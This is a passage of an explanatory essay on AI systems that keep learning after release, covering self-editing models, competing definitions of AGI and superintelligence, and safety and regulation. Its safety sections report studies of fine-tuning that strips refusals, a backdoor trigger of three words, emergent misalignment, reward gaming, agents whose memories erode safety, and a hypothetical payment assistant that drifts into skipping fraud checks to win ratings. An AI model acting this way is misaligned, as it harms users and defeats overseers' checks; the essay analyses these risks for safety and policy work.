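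The second is the study of self-editing mentioned in the first section, *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026). A Qwen3.5 model with 27 billion weights received its graded answers to practice problems and could run code on its own weights, but it couldn't compute gradients. It looked for a direction in its internal activity that was linked to its failures, then reduced what a layer added in that direction by a percentage it chose. A 30% reduction, for example, would cut 10 units to 7. The model could test the edited version on practice problems before deciding whether to submit it.

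In eight sessions, the model submitted three edits and withdrew the other five. Two of the submitted edits brought a clear improvement, of up to 6.6 points. The model also repaired a copy of itself after the researchers overwrote part of one layer with noise. The damaged copy solved almost nothing, and the repair restored it to 83% of the original accuracy on image tasks. Smaller models in the same family did much worse. The one with 9 billion weights submitted an edit that lowered its accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

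These results are remarkable, but they are closer to fixing a fault than to learning a job. Both language models often repeated themselves until they reached their length limit. In one case, the Qwen model wrote the same sentence 549 times and never answered. Astra couldn't improve a small Google model that rarely had this problem. Neither experiment tested whether a model could add a new fact or an unfamiliar skill to its weights. Fazl Barez, an Oxford researcher who wasn't involved in the MIT work, thinks Astra could probably make these edits only because it had trained on earlier experiments by people. The Hindustan Times notes that the models Astra edited were thousands of times smaller than Astra.

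### What these methods leave open

Forgetting looks manageable in these experiments, at least for a few large stages or a modest number of facts. But researchers chose what the model should learn in nearly all of them, whereas an accountant's assistant would have to choose for itself. At 2,000 words an hour, it might read 16,000 words in a working day, and the purchase-order rule might take up about twenty of them. Some of the rest will be wrong, such as a client's mistyped tax number, and some will soon be out of date. A method that stores new information with little forgetting would store the mistyped number just as reliably. Lampinen also points out that a model can't train on synthetic documents about everything it reads, so a working system needs some way to judge what will matter later.

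It also needs to know whether it did well. Fan and colleagues supplied graded mathematics answers, but nobody grades most invoices. A client who pays late may have disliked the invoice or may be short of money. Cursor's coding model, which the company retrains every few hours with modest gains, is the clearest case of a product whose weights change because of live use. The retraining works partly because a great many programmers accept or reject code within minutes. Software error messages are another possible signal. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) describes a variant of self-distillation in which the teacher sees these messages instead of the correct answer. This method would suit a rejected tax form better than an invoice that annoys a client.

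Patel's idea of many copies that pool what they learn has a further difficulty, because the copies' changes may not combine correctly even when each copy is right about its own firm. Suppose the three-weight model, already trained on firm A, gains a weight for a third firm, C. One copy then learns that B wants numbers, while another learns that C does. Each copy lowers the shared weight by 0.75 and its own firm's weight by 0.75. Averaging the two sets of changes gives B and C scores of −0.625, which is too weak. Adding them gives −1.75, which is too strong, and moves A's score to −0.5, so the model would now write A's months as numbers. Training one model on both copies' data would work, and this is essentially what Cursor does.

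Pooling the data also means using clients' confidential material, and replay makes this worse because someone has to store the old examples. Chen and colleagues call the privacy concerns about stored examples unresolved. Giving each firm its own weights would avoid most of these problems, but then no firm would benefit from what the assistant learned at another.

Separate weights may not need much storage. In Lin and colleagues' model, the 500 slots for one fact would take up about 1 megabyte at two bytes per number, and the entire memory about 2 gigabytes. The written rule, by comparison, takes up roughly a hundred bytes. Running and checking thousands of different models could take considerably more resources than storing them, since each update might need its own tests.

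### The reported model from Safe Superintelligence

Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, may have been working on these problems, but it has said very little about how. When Nvidia invested in July 2026, Sutskever said the research focused on "overlooked aspects of how the human brain functions", according to The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab*. The companies expected the deal to increase the lab's computing power tenfold.

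*Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site 机器之心, traces the August rumors of a model that learns continually to three statements that people put together. Gavin Baker, whose fund had invested in the company, said on a podcast that it planned to release its first model that month. Martin Casado, a partner at another investor, Andreessen Horowitz, then announced that he had access to the most important model of the year, but did not name it. On the same day, the AI commentator Andrew Curran shared a rumor, which he called unverified, that a laboratory outside the leading group had made a breakthrough in continual learning. 机器之心 also noted that the company had published no research in its first two years.

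The Israeli newspaper Globes went further on August 26, citing unnamed experts who described a model whose weights change in real time as it reads a document. Its most specific evidence was a post by a University of Toronto researcher, who said that a model from an anonymous company knew everything he had written in 15 years. Even if the model was Safe Superintelligence's, the post doesn't show that its weights had changed, because a good search through his writings or a very long context window could have the same effect.

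No release seems to have followed in the next two months. On October 22, Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* described the company's goal and its $8 billion in funding but mentioned no model or paper. The rumors are therefore weak evidence that anyone has solved continual learning. If the model became available, a tester could easily check them by teaching it an unfamiliar skill, removing its notes and stored conversations, and testing a month later whether it still had the skill and whether its other abilities had suffered.

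## Whether superintelligence should be defined by knowledge or by the ability to learn

Some definitions of AGI and superintelligence are based on what a system can do now, others on how well it learns, and several on both. If Safe Superintelligence releases a model that keeps learning, people could therefore agree on everything it can do and still disagree about whether it is a superintelligence.

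Two imagined systems illustrate the differences. The finished system is better than any person at every profession that existed when it was released, but it can't learn new skills. The fast learner starts with the general education of a bright 15-year-old, and after a week of study and practice, it can do any one profession better than any person.

The finished system is a slightly odd idea, because almost every profession involves some learning. An accountant, for example, has to learn how each client keeps its books. So suppose the finished system can use facts in its context window but can't learn new skills after release.

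### Performance on the day of the test

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This requires less than the ability to do every single job, which is how Patel described it to Sutskever. The finished system meets the definition immediately, but the fast learner doesn't, since on its first day it outperforms hardly anyone at paid work. If there were 500 professions of equal value and it learned one a week, a single copy would need 251 weeks, or nearly five years, to learn more than half of them. Together, 251 copies would meet the definition in one week, if a group of copies counts as one system.

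In *Position*, a Google DeepMind paper, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) approve of the charter's focus on what a system can do rather than how it works. But they point out that some abilities, such as artistic creativity, may have no well-defined economic value. They propose a scale of levels instead. A system is Competent at a task if it does at least as well as the median adult who has the relevant skill. It is Expert at the 90th percentile, Exceptional at the 99th and Superhuman if it outperforms everyone. An AGI is rated at a given level if it reaches that level on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, and an artificial superintelligence is Superhuman across such a range. They rated the chatbots of September 2023 as Emerging, the level below Competent.

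The scale in "Levels of AGI" looks like a pure measure of performance, but Morris and colleagues also consider learning new skills a prerequisite for generality, because no developer can prepare a system for every possible use. They leave open whether a system has to pass tests of learning or can make up for failing them by doing well at other tasks. The finished system, which would fail those tests, is a superintelligence if it can make up for them, but otherwise may not even be an AGI. The fast learner would probably be rated Emerging on release day, despite being Superhuman at learning. Morris and colleagues want to judge systems by their potential, but by potential they mean the tasks a system has shown it can do, whether or not anyone uses it for them.

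### A formula that rewards learning indirectly

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, started from psychologists' definitions of human intelligence and condensed them into the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then wrote this as a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here *π* is the agent, a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far. An environment *μ*, such as a game or a job, sends the agent observations and rewards. *E* is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards add up to at most 1. *V* is the agent's expected total reward in a given environment. *K*(*μ*) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum, so 10 extra bits reduce it to about a thousandth.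 This weighting favors agents that assume the simplest explanation for what they observe.

The formula has no separate term for learning, but learning raises an agent's score because the agent doesn't know in advance which environment it is in. The chess computer Deep Blue would do very well at chess and badly almost everywhere else, so Legg and Hutter rank it below a very basic program that records which actions have led to reward after each observation. The finished system would score far above Deep Blue, but it would fail in the many environments that don't resemble any profession.

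The formula also doesn't distinguish between learning in the weights and learning in context. The agent's rule can stay fixed as long as it takes the whole history into account. A frozen model with an unlimited context window could therefore score as high as a model that changes its weights, if it used the context well enough.

How much the speed of learning matters depends on the time scale. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that earns about 0.9 per step almost from the start with one that averages 0.2 while it explores for 80 steps and then earns 1.0. After 100 steps, their totals are about 90 and 36. The explorer catches up at step 640, and by step 1,000 it leads 936 to 900. They think people who disagree about whether a child is as intelligent as an adult are also disagreeing about the time scale.

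Nobody can use the formula directly as a test, because no program can calculate *K* for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011) tried to approximate the formula in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* and acknowledged that it is hard to turn into a practical test.

### Skill and the ability to acquire it

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), AI researcher François Chollet defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skills over a range of tasks, not as the skills it already has. Under this definition, a fair measure must account for what the system knew beforehand, how much experience it had, and how different the tasks were from anything it had practiced.

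Chollet's reason is that a developer can make a program skilled by giving it enough data. A program could play a video game well by storing the right action for a huge number of situations and looking up the nearest match, but it would have learned almost nothing it could use elsewhere. Chollet's real example is OpenAI Five, which practiced the video game Dota 2 for the equivalent of 45,000 years and beat top players. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who weren't champions took only days to find reliable ways to beat it.

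Chollet distinguishes between an intelligent system, which learns, and the skill program it produces. For a game-playing network, the intelligent system includes the training algorithm, and the frozen network is only the skill program. By this account, any intelligence belongs to the process that produced the network, however well it plays. The distinction fits language models less well, because Chollet allows a skill program to adapt to new situations within its task, and a language model's task can be almost anything someone might write.

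Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", meaning a system that could adapt to exceed people at any task people can do, and also to useful tasks that people can't do. They measure such a system by how fast it learns. They don't expect one system to be best at everything, and say that protein folding and laundry folding should be done by different AIs.

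A system can learn quickly without learning efficiently. If 10,000 copies of the fast learner practiced accountancy for a week and pooled the results, they would have about 192 years of practice. Their learning would be fast by Goldfeder's measure but inefficient by Chollet's. Which measure is better depends on whether that much practice is available. Copies can practice on millions of simulated invoices, but a small firm may have only a few hundred real ones.

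Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that learning is easier to assess than performance, because testers of performance would have to check an ever-growing list of tasks. This seems too optimistic, because testers of learning also have to choose what the system should learn, and the researchers deliberately leave open which tasks are useful enough to count.

### Profiles of human abilities

Another approach is to give AI the kinds of tests that psychologists give people. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores ten abilities, including general knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and long-term memory storage, each worth 10% of the total. A score of 100% means AGI. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, and both scored 0% on long-term memory storage. One example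 task for that ability is to format a balance sheet to a new standard that the user discussed earlier in the week.

The finished system could score at most 90%, so it would not be an AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with this profile would have a kind of "amnesia" that its high total score hides. The fast learner would probably lose some points for knowledge and mathematics at first, but could make them up within a few weeks. It would not have to learn every profession, because the standard is one educated person.

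Critics of the scoring think a zero for memory should count for more. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, questions whether a system that can't retain anything new is generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) tries other ways of averaging the scores. GPT-5 got 67% for fluency in recalling what it knows and 0% for avoiding made-up answers. The ordinary average is 33.5%, but the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes a root, is close to zero. A geometric mean of all ten abilities would likewise give the finished system a score close to zero.

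*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a more recent framework from Google DeepMind, also has ten faculties, including learning. The researchers would compare an AI with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, and they expect any system below the median in one faculty to struggle with some real work. They would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, so an assistant that kept good notes could do well on memory. Hendrycks and colleagues are stricter and regard long context windows and document search as workarounds that hide a missing ability.

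### The two systems compared

Sutskever accepted a definition of superintelligence as a mind that can learn to do every job. This is close to Murray Shanahan's 2015 definition of AGI, which Morris and colleagues quote, as an AI that can learn as broad a range of tasks as a human. So the ability to learn is not enough to distinguish superintelligence from ordinary general intelligence. A capable person could learn most jobs, given several years for each. A superintelligence would have to learn faster, become better than people at the jobs, or learn more of them than a person could in a lifetime.

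Patel asked Sutskever whether a superintelligence would just learn extremely fast or would also have a bigger pool of strategies. Sutskever replied that people have different intuitions about this and that it would be very powerful, but he didn't specify which of the two he meant.

The table applies the definitions to both systems on the day of release. One definition, which Hendrycks and colleagues take from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, requires a superintelligence to greatly exceed people in virtually all domains of interest.

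| What the definition measures | Finished system | Fast learner |
|---|---|---|
| Outperforming people at most paid work (OpenAI's charter) | AGI | Not yet |
| Percentile among skilled adults on most cognitive tasks | Superintelligence, unless tests of learning are compulsory | Emerging AGI |
| Greatly exceeding people in virtually all domains | Superintelligence | Not yet |
| Reward over all computable environments | Limited outside the professions | Probably higher, if it can learn more than professions |
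| Efficiency in acquiring skills | Very low | High, if it needs little practice |
| Ten abilities of an educated adult | Not AGI, at most 90% | Nearly AGI |
| Speed of adapting to useful tasks | Does not qualify | Qualifies, if it can also learn useful tasks that people can't do |
| Ability to learn every job (Sutskever) | Does not qualify | Superintelligence |

Most of the disagreement would disappear over time, as the fast learner added professions (provided it didn't forget the old ones) and the finished system went out of date.

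### Where on the learning curve to release

Sutskever raised the problem himself when he asked of a safe superintelligence, "Where on the curve of continual learning is it going to be?" A simple learning curve shows why one number can't answer this:

$$P(t) = C - (C - P_0)\,e^{-t/T}$$

*P*(*t*) is performance after *t* days, *P*<sub>0</sub> is performance at the start, *C* is the highest level the learner can reach, and *T* sets how long learning takes. Suppose the fast learner starts accountancy at 10 points out of 100, can reach 100, and has a *T* of 2 days. It scores about 45 after one day, 80 after three and 97 after seven. If the finished system always scores 95, the fast learner overtakes it on the sixth day. Real learning is less smooth, but any learner has a starting level, a ceiling and a pace.

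The performance definitions are based on *P*<sub>0</sub>, while Sutskever's proposal is based on *C* and perhaps *T*. One way to combine them is to specify how long a system has to learn, for example by calling it superintelligent if it can outperform people at any profession after a week. Both the finished system and the fast learner would then qualify, whereas only the finished system would qualify if no time were allowed.

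The developer also partly chooses how much a system knows at release, so it need not start out like Sutskever's 15-year-old. A company with a fast-learning system could have it study all 500 professions first, and customers would then get a system that knew every profession and could still learn. It would need the trial and error that Sutskever expects after release only for knowledge found inside workplaces, such as one firm's rules for invoices.

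### What a test of learning has to specify

The claim that a system can learn any profession in a week is too vague to test until the tester settles at least five things.

If a model has already read every accounting textbook, giving it a week to learn accountancy mostly tests what it knew beforehand. Chollet would use only tasks that rely on knowledge people seem to be born with, such as a sense of objects, goals, small numbers and basic geometry. That excludes language, and therefore practically every profession. A more practical test would measure the system's performance before the week begins and use rules invented after its training ended, such as the tax code of a fictional country. Burnell and colleagues recommend keeping test tasks private and having outsiders check the results.

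To measure a system's experience, the tester has to count examples, attempts and corrections across all its copies. Otherwise, 192 years of combined practice could be reported as one week. The tester also has to count help from people, because an expert who explains every mistake deserves some of the credit for what the system learns.

Nobody can test a system on every profession, so the tester has to sample them. If a system mastered 20 professions chosen at random, the share of all professions it could master might still be as low as 86%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To rule out a share below 95%, the tester would need to see it master 59 out of 59.

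The tester needs to set a deadline, because with unlimited time even trying every possible answer would eventually work. The tester should also check later whether the system still has the new skill and can still do the professions it learned before.

A measure of the ability to learn should account for the resources used, including the staff who prepare lessons and check the work. A week of learning on a whole data center is a different achievement from a week of learning on a single chip.

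Comparing a system with people makes the test much harder to run. Burnell and colleagues want people to do the same tasks under the same conditions, but training someone as an accountant takes years. Testers will probably use small skills that people can learn in an afternoon, as ARC-AGI-3 does with puzzle games, and then have to guess how well the results carry over to professions. Burnell and colleagues list learning among the areas where good tests are most lacking.

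### The case for judging present performance

Tests of existing skill are easier to run than tests of learning ability. Legg and Hutter note that standard intelligence tests are static, meaning they measure what people know and how well they solve isolated problems. A dynamic test gives feedback after each problem and measures how the person improves. It takes more of the tester's time and gives the tester more chances to influence the result. Software could give dynamic tests to machines, at least where a program can check the answers.

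Employers also pay for work, and a hospital that needs a surgeon tonight can't use a system that will be superb next week. This argument is weaker when the hospital can wait. Employers hire graduates for what they will learn, and a week's training is short compared with the six months that Patel thinks a new employee needs. But mistakes made during the training still harm someone. A patient whom the system treats on its second day doesn't benefit from how quickly it improves afterward, so Burnell and colleagues are right that tests of general abilities can't replace tests of the work a system will do.

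The same is true of people whom a system might harm. Hendrycks and colleagues define one type of AI that could create a pandemic pathogen and another that could carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They define both by what the system can do, and note that such systems could arrive before AGI. Morris and colleagues also link risks to levels of performance. They expect job losses at the Expert level and think the most extreme risks are most likely at the Exceptional level and above. A regulator who relied on Sutskever's definition might restrict the fast learner and overlook the finished system, even though the finished system would be far more dangerous on the first day.

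But a regulator who measured only present performance would make the opposite mistake. The fast learner might fail every test of dangerous skills and then pass them all a week later, without its developer having released anything new. A regulator therefore needs to know both what the system can do now and how long it would take to learn the dangerous skills.

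## What makes a system safe if it learns after release

A frozen model that passes a good safety test in January should pass the same test in December, because its safety is a property of one set of weights, which the developer can test before release. A system that learns from its users might fail the test by December, even if nobody has attacked it or released a new version. Its safety depends on every state that experience could lead it to.

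Let *S*(*θ*) be the share of tasks on which a system in state *θ* keeps to its safety rules, and *s* the lowest share the developer will accept. The two requirements are then

$$\text{frozen: } S(\theta_0) \ge s \qquad\qquad \text{learner: } S(\theta) \ge s \ \text{ for every } \theta \in R(\theta_0)$$

where *θ*<sub>0</sub> is the state at release and *R*(*θ*<sub>0</sub>) is the set of states the system could reach from there. The state includes saved notes as well as weights, so a frozen model with a growing file of notes counts as a learner here.

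The set of reachable states can be enormous. If each day brought one of only two kinds of customer, there would be 2<sup>365</sup>, or about 10<sup>110</sup>, possible sequences of customers in the first year. Many of these sequences would leave the system in much the same state, but nobody could test them all. No employer can show that a new accountant would stay honest through every possible career, either. A realistic aim is to make bad states rare and to notice them early.

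### A year of customers who reward shortcuts

Suppose an assistant pays a firm's suppliers. When a supplier's bank details change, the assistant is supposed to phone the supplier before paying, because fraudsters send false changes. At release, it skips the call 1% of the time. The developer's limit is 2%, so the assistant passes.

The calls delay payment by a day, and customers give higher ratings when payments go out quickly. The assistant learns from the ratings, and each week its odds of skipping the call rise by 10%:

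$$\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} = 1.1^{\,t} \times \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}$$

Here *p<sub>t</sub>* is the chance that it skips a call after *t* weeks.

| Time since release | Calls skipped by the learner | Calls skipped by a frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| At release | 1% | 1% |
| 13 weeks | 3% | 1% |
| 26 weeks | 11% | 1% |
| 39 weeks | 29% | 1% |
| 52 weeks | 59% | 1% |

By the eighth week, the learner would fail the test it had passed to be released. No customer wanted it to be careless, but if nobody attempted fraud that year, the ratings would not have shown the danger.

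The growth rate is invented, but experiments have produced similar behavior. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) simulated a customer service agent that saved its experiences and their ratings. Its behavior stayed stable for about 50 rounds. Then it granted an unreasonable refund, got a high rating, and began to associate refunds with good ratings. By round 60 its safety had collapsed. The change was sudden in this case, so a developer can't count on having time to react to a slow drift.

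### Harmless lessons that weaken refusals

Further training can accidentally undo a model's safety training. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers. They then gave it 330 requests that broke the model makers' rules and had GPT-4 rate the responses for harm. The share with the worst rating rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. For a small Llama 2 model, it rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. Deliberately training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, which cost less than $0.20, raised the share from 1.8% to 88.8%.

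Further training can make a model harmful in ways nobody asked for, beyond making it stop refusing requests. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues described this effect, called emergent misalignment. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't mention them. The model then gave hostile or harmful answers to about a fifth of a set of questions unrelated to code. The effect largely disappeared when the training requests said that the insecure code was for a security class.

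*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that the effect appears in many model families and even when training changes very few parameters, but researchers still disagree about the cause. The type of bad behavior depends on the training data. Models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while models trained on incorrect advice tend to give directly harmful recommendations.

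A payment assistant that learns from customer ratings has no reason to study insecure code, but it might learn to game the ratings. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found that misalignment rose when models in reinforcement learning began to exploit flaws in their scoring, but not in runs where the model never discovered how to do so. This suggests that an assistant that learns to game its ratings might also become misaligned in other ways, although a customer's rating is a much vaguer signal than the scores in these experiments.

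Shao and colleagues also tested models that train themselves. One group of models generated their own coding problems and learned by solving them. They became less safe as training went on, even though the problems contained nothing explicitly harmful. Another agent practiced using a computer, focusing on its own failures. Afterward it carried out harmful instructions that it had previously refused, and it no longer avoided phishing sites.

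### The same problem without new weights

Saved notes can also make a system less safe. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent built on a large Qwen model work through programming tasks for three rounds and write down useful strategies. The agent's refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4% without notes to 54.4% with them. The share of requests for which it produced the harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. With the notes, it tried and failed on the remaining 25%.

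Agents can become less safe by learning from harmless tasks. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents collect memories only from harmless tasks, such as finding things on websites. With these memories, GPT-4o's success rate on harmful web requests rose from 37% to 51%, and the other six models tested also became less safe. When the researchers replaced GPT-4o's memories with extra instructions of the same length, the rate was 38%, so the content of the memories was responsible, rather than a long prompt distracting the model from its safety training. Most of the memories described how to get a task done, and none described when to refuse one, so they seem to have pushed the agent toward acting.

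*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) reports the biggest effect in this literature, but the way its tests were chosen exaggerates it. The study gave agents a fictional person's email, calendar, health records and finances, and let them improve their own instructions, memory or tools while they worked. The agents that learned then failed 43.9% of 720 safety tests, while copies that hadn't learned failed none. The zero is largely because the researchers had searched for tests that the copies passed and the learners failed. Across all 3,435 attempts during that search, the difference was real but much smaller, with the learners failing 32% of the time and the copies 24%.

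Learning also made the agents more useful, raising the share of tasks they completed in the 720 selected tests from 35.7% to 47.2%. The failures often came from habits that were useful in one task but harmful in another. One agent wrote a tool that removed private details only if the user asked, which was convenient for the original task but dangerous later. Tools led to failures most often, in 56% of tests, compared with 39% for changed instructions and 37% for changed memory.

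### Updates that leave good behavior intact

Learning does not necessarily make a system less safe. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports attempts to produce emergent misalignment in 12 openly available models, which succeeded consistently in only two. The models usually mastered the new task before they became misaligned, so in most cases stopping early avoided the problem while keeping over 90% of the improvement on the task. For models whose training the researchers couldn't interrupt, smaller steps removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

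This is encouraging for a developer that trains a model once on a known task, but it is harder to apply to an assistant that never finishes training. Larger models also had more severe misalignment, and both of the consistent cases were models with more than 200 billion weights, so results from small models may be too optimistic.

Other methods select training examples more carefully. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) uses the concept of a safety basin, a region of weights within which a model stays safe. Training can move the weights toward the edge of this basin, and some examples move them further than others. When the researchers trained a model with 7 billion weights only on examples that produced medium-sized changes to those weights, the basin stayed about as wide as before.

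How a model interprets its training may also matter. In *Shallow Beliefs*, some models learned to exploit their scoring under instructions that presented this as acceptable. On other tests, they were about as well aligned as models that had never exploited it. This fits Betley's finding about the security class. The researchers also tried to instill the same belief beforehand by training a model on documents that described the exploits as compatible with good behavior. The model stated the belief, even under adversarial questioning, but didn't get the same protection. A model's stated values may therefore be a poor guide to what it will learn from a bad example.

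The simplest fixes only partly worked. Shao and colleagues told their coding agent to treat its notes as references, not rules, which raised refusals from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. Qi and colleagues mixed examples of refusals into the harmless training data. The share of responses with the worst rating fell from 31.8% to about 20%, but it had been 5.5% before any training. Zhao and colleagues found that memories of refusing harmful requests made agents safer, but the agents then also refused some harmless requests. The payment assistant might similarly become too cautious and phone every supplier about every invoice.

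### How to test something that will change

If a system keeps learning, a test it passed before release is weak evidence of how it will behave a year later. Suppose the developer keeps testing by comparing each week's version of the payment assistant with the previous week's, and releases the new one if nothing has become notably worse. After the first week, skipped calls have risen from 1% to 1.1%. Reliably detecting a change that small would take more than 160,000 test payments per version, so the developer could approve every weekly update and still end up with an assistant that skips 59% of calls after a year. About 600 payments per version would be enough to detect the difference between the original version and the one at 13 weeks. The developer should therefore compare each update with the version that first passed, as well as with the previous one.

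The developer could also test the learning itself by giving copies of the assistant a simulated year of customers who reward shortcuts. Das and colleagues do something similar by searching for sequences of ordinary tasks that lead to failures. But a clean result has limited value. If 300 simulated years all end well, the true share that end badly could still be 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. With 100,000 customers, that would be 1,000 bad assistants.

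Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity before training on narrow data could help predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterward. A developer might use this to find weak points before release, but would still have to guess what customers will teach the system.

Some bad behavior may also appear only in situations that the tests leave out. Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests that ended in three special words and to refuse those that didn't. The model looked almost safe in an ordinary audit, where 4.2% of its responses got the worst rating, but that rose to 63.3% when the researchers added the three words. They trained in this behavior deliberately, but a learner could develop a milder version by accident, for example by skipping the phone call only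 for one impatient customer.

Developers can therefore also monitor the system while it works. Das and colleagues built a monitor that reads an agent's written reasoning before the agent acts. It caught 56 of 79 harmful responses and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It stopped about 90% of the harm when the fault was in the agent's instructions or memory, but only 55% when the fault was in a tool the agent had written, because the reasoning could look harmless while the tool leaked data.

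### Laws written for planned changes

The European Union's AI Act already covers systems that keep learning. The provider of a high-risk system, such as one that decides who gets credit, has to show that it meets the Act's requirements before putting it on the market. The system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, which is a later change to its purpose or one that affects compliance and that the provider didn't plan for in the first assessment. If the system keeps learning, changes don't count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documents. Providers must also limit feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence what it learns from later.

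The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes a similar approach to medical software. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the planned changes, how the manufacturer will make and test them, and their risks. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. The FDA's guidance allows software to update automatically and to differ between hospitals, but the device's intended use must stay the same.

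Both systems work well for a program that reads X-rays and will later need to adapt to a new scanner, but they don't fit the learner Sutskever described, because nobody can list in advance everything it will learn. The payment assistant probably isn't high-risk under the Act. If it were, its drift from 1% to 59% would look like a substantial modification, even though nobody had decided to make it, and it would be hard to tell in which week the provider should have applied for a new assessment.

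The amount of training is also a poor measure of how much a system has changed. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model normally takes on a provider's legal duties only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. But Qi and colleagues removed most of a model's refusals with fine-tuning that cost less than 20 cents.

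Professional licensing might suit a system that keeps learning better than pre-approval does, because nobody has to predict what the system will learn. Doctors pass examinations, work under supervision, and can lose their license later. A regulator could let a system study medicine but require it to pass a test before it treats anyone and again at intervals afterward. This is slower than pre-approval, and an examiner would have to test each copy that had learned separately from the others.

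### Copies that share what they learn

A further problem comes from an idea Patel put to Sutskever, that copies of an AI could learn different jobs and pool the results. Patel pointed out that the pooled model would be "functionally" superintelligent even if the learning algorithm never changed. The AI may therefore not need to repeatedly improve its own code, which many discussions of superintelligence assume it will do.

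If a company trained one model on data from all the deployed copies, that model could be more dangerous than any single copy. For example, one copy might learn microbiology in a hospital while another learned how a chemical supplier checks its customers. Neither organization would have a reason to worry, but the pooled model would combine both kinds of knowledge.

Pooling can also spread a mistake. Suppose each of 1,000 copies has a 1 in 1,000 chance of learning a harmful habit in a given week. The chance that at least one copy learns such a habit that week is 63%, and if the company pools everything without checking, the habit could reach all of them. But pooling also lets the company compare a lesson from one copy with the experience of the other 999 before accepting it, whereas 1,000 separate learners would need 1,000 separate inspections.

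Sutskever agreed that broad deployment could bring very rapid economic growth, though he thought the world's size and slowness might hold it back. He expected countries with friendlier rules to grow faster. If so, a government that required checks on pooled learning would face pressure to relax them.

Rules aimed at AI that builds its own successor might not cover a system that learns after release. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, Amodei has proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much more capable model to develop the next one. A company that only pools the experience of its model's copies might not be developing a successor, unless the law treated each pooled update as one.

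### Gradual release and care for sentient life

Sutskever's company was founded to build a safe superintelligence directly, without selling weaker products first. In his interview with Patel, he sounded less committed to this. He said that over the previous year he had come to care more about releasing AI incrementally and early, because even most people who work on AI can't imagine how powerful it will be until they see it. He added that any plan, including the direct one, would involve a gradual release.

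Patel also argued that engineers rarely make things safe just by thinking about them. Airplanes crash less often and Linux has fewer obvious bugs than decades ago mainly because people used them, noticed failures and fixed them. This is a good argument for gradual release, but it works better for airplanes than for systems that keep learning, because an airplane's design doesn't change while investigators study a crash. A learning system does keep changing, so a good record in its first month is weaker evidence about its twelfth. A careful release would therefore have to limit how fast the system learns as well as how many people use it.

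Sutskever predicted that companies would become much more "paranoid" about safety once AI began to feel powerful, and that fierce competitors would start to cooperate. Events in 2026 partly match this prediction. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security. Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, according to Diario TI.

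Sutskever proposed building an AI that is "robustly aligned to care about sentient life". He thought this might be easier than making an AI care about people alone, because the AI would itself be sentient. He compared this to human empathy for animals, which he attributed to the brain modeling others with the same circuits it uses to model itself.

Patel objected that most sentient beings would eventually be AIs, perhaps trillions of them. With one trillion sentient AIs and 8 billion people, people would be less than 1% of the total. An AI that gave every sentient being equal weight might sacrifice human interests without being misaligned. Sutskever conceded that this might not be the best criterion, but wanted it on a short list of ideas for companies to consider. Later in the interview, he mentioned caring for people and being democratic as alternatives.

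The argument from empathy also has weak points. Nobody knows whether AIs will be sentient, and if they aren't, the main reason for expecting this kind of care to be easier disappears. Human empathy for animals hasn't stopped people from farming them, and Sutskever acknowledged that people might not consider it strong enough. In a system that keeps learning, the care would also have to survive years of experience, including any that changed the system's idea of which beings are sentient.

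Sutskever considered a long-run arrangement in which everyone has a personal AI that earns money and argues politically on their behalf. He worried that people would then just read its reports and stop taking part. The only stable answer he offered, though he said he didn't like it, was for people to merge with AI through some kind of brain implant, so that they understood whatever it understood.

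### Limits on power

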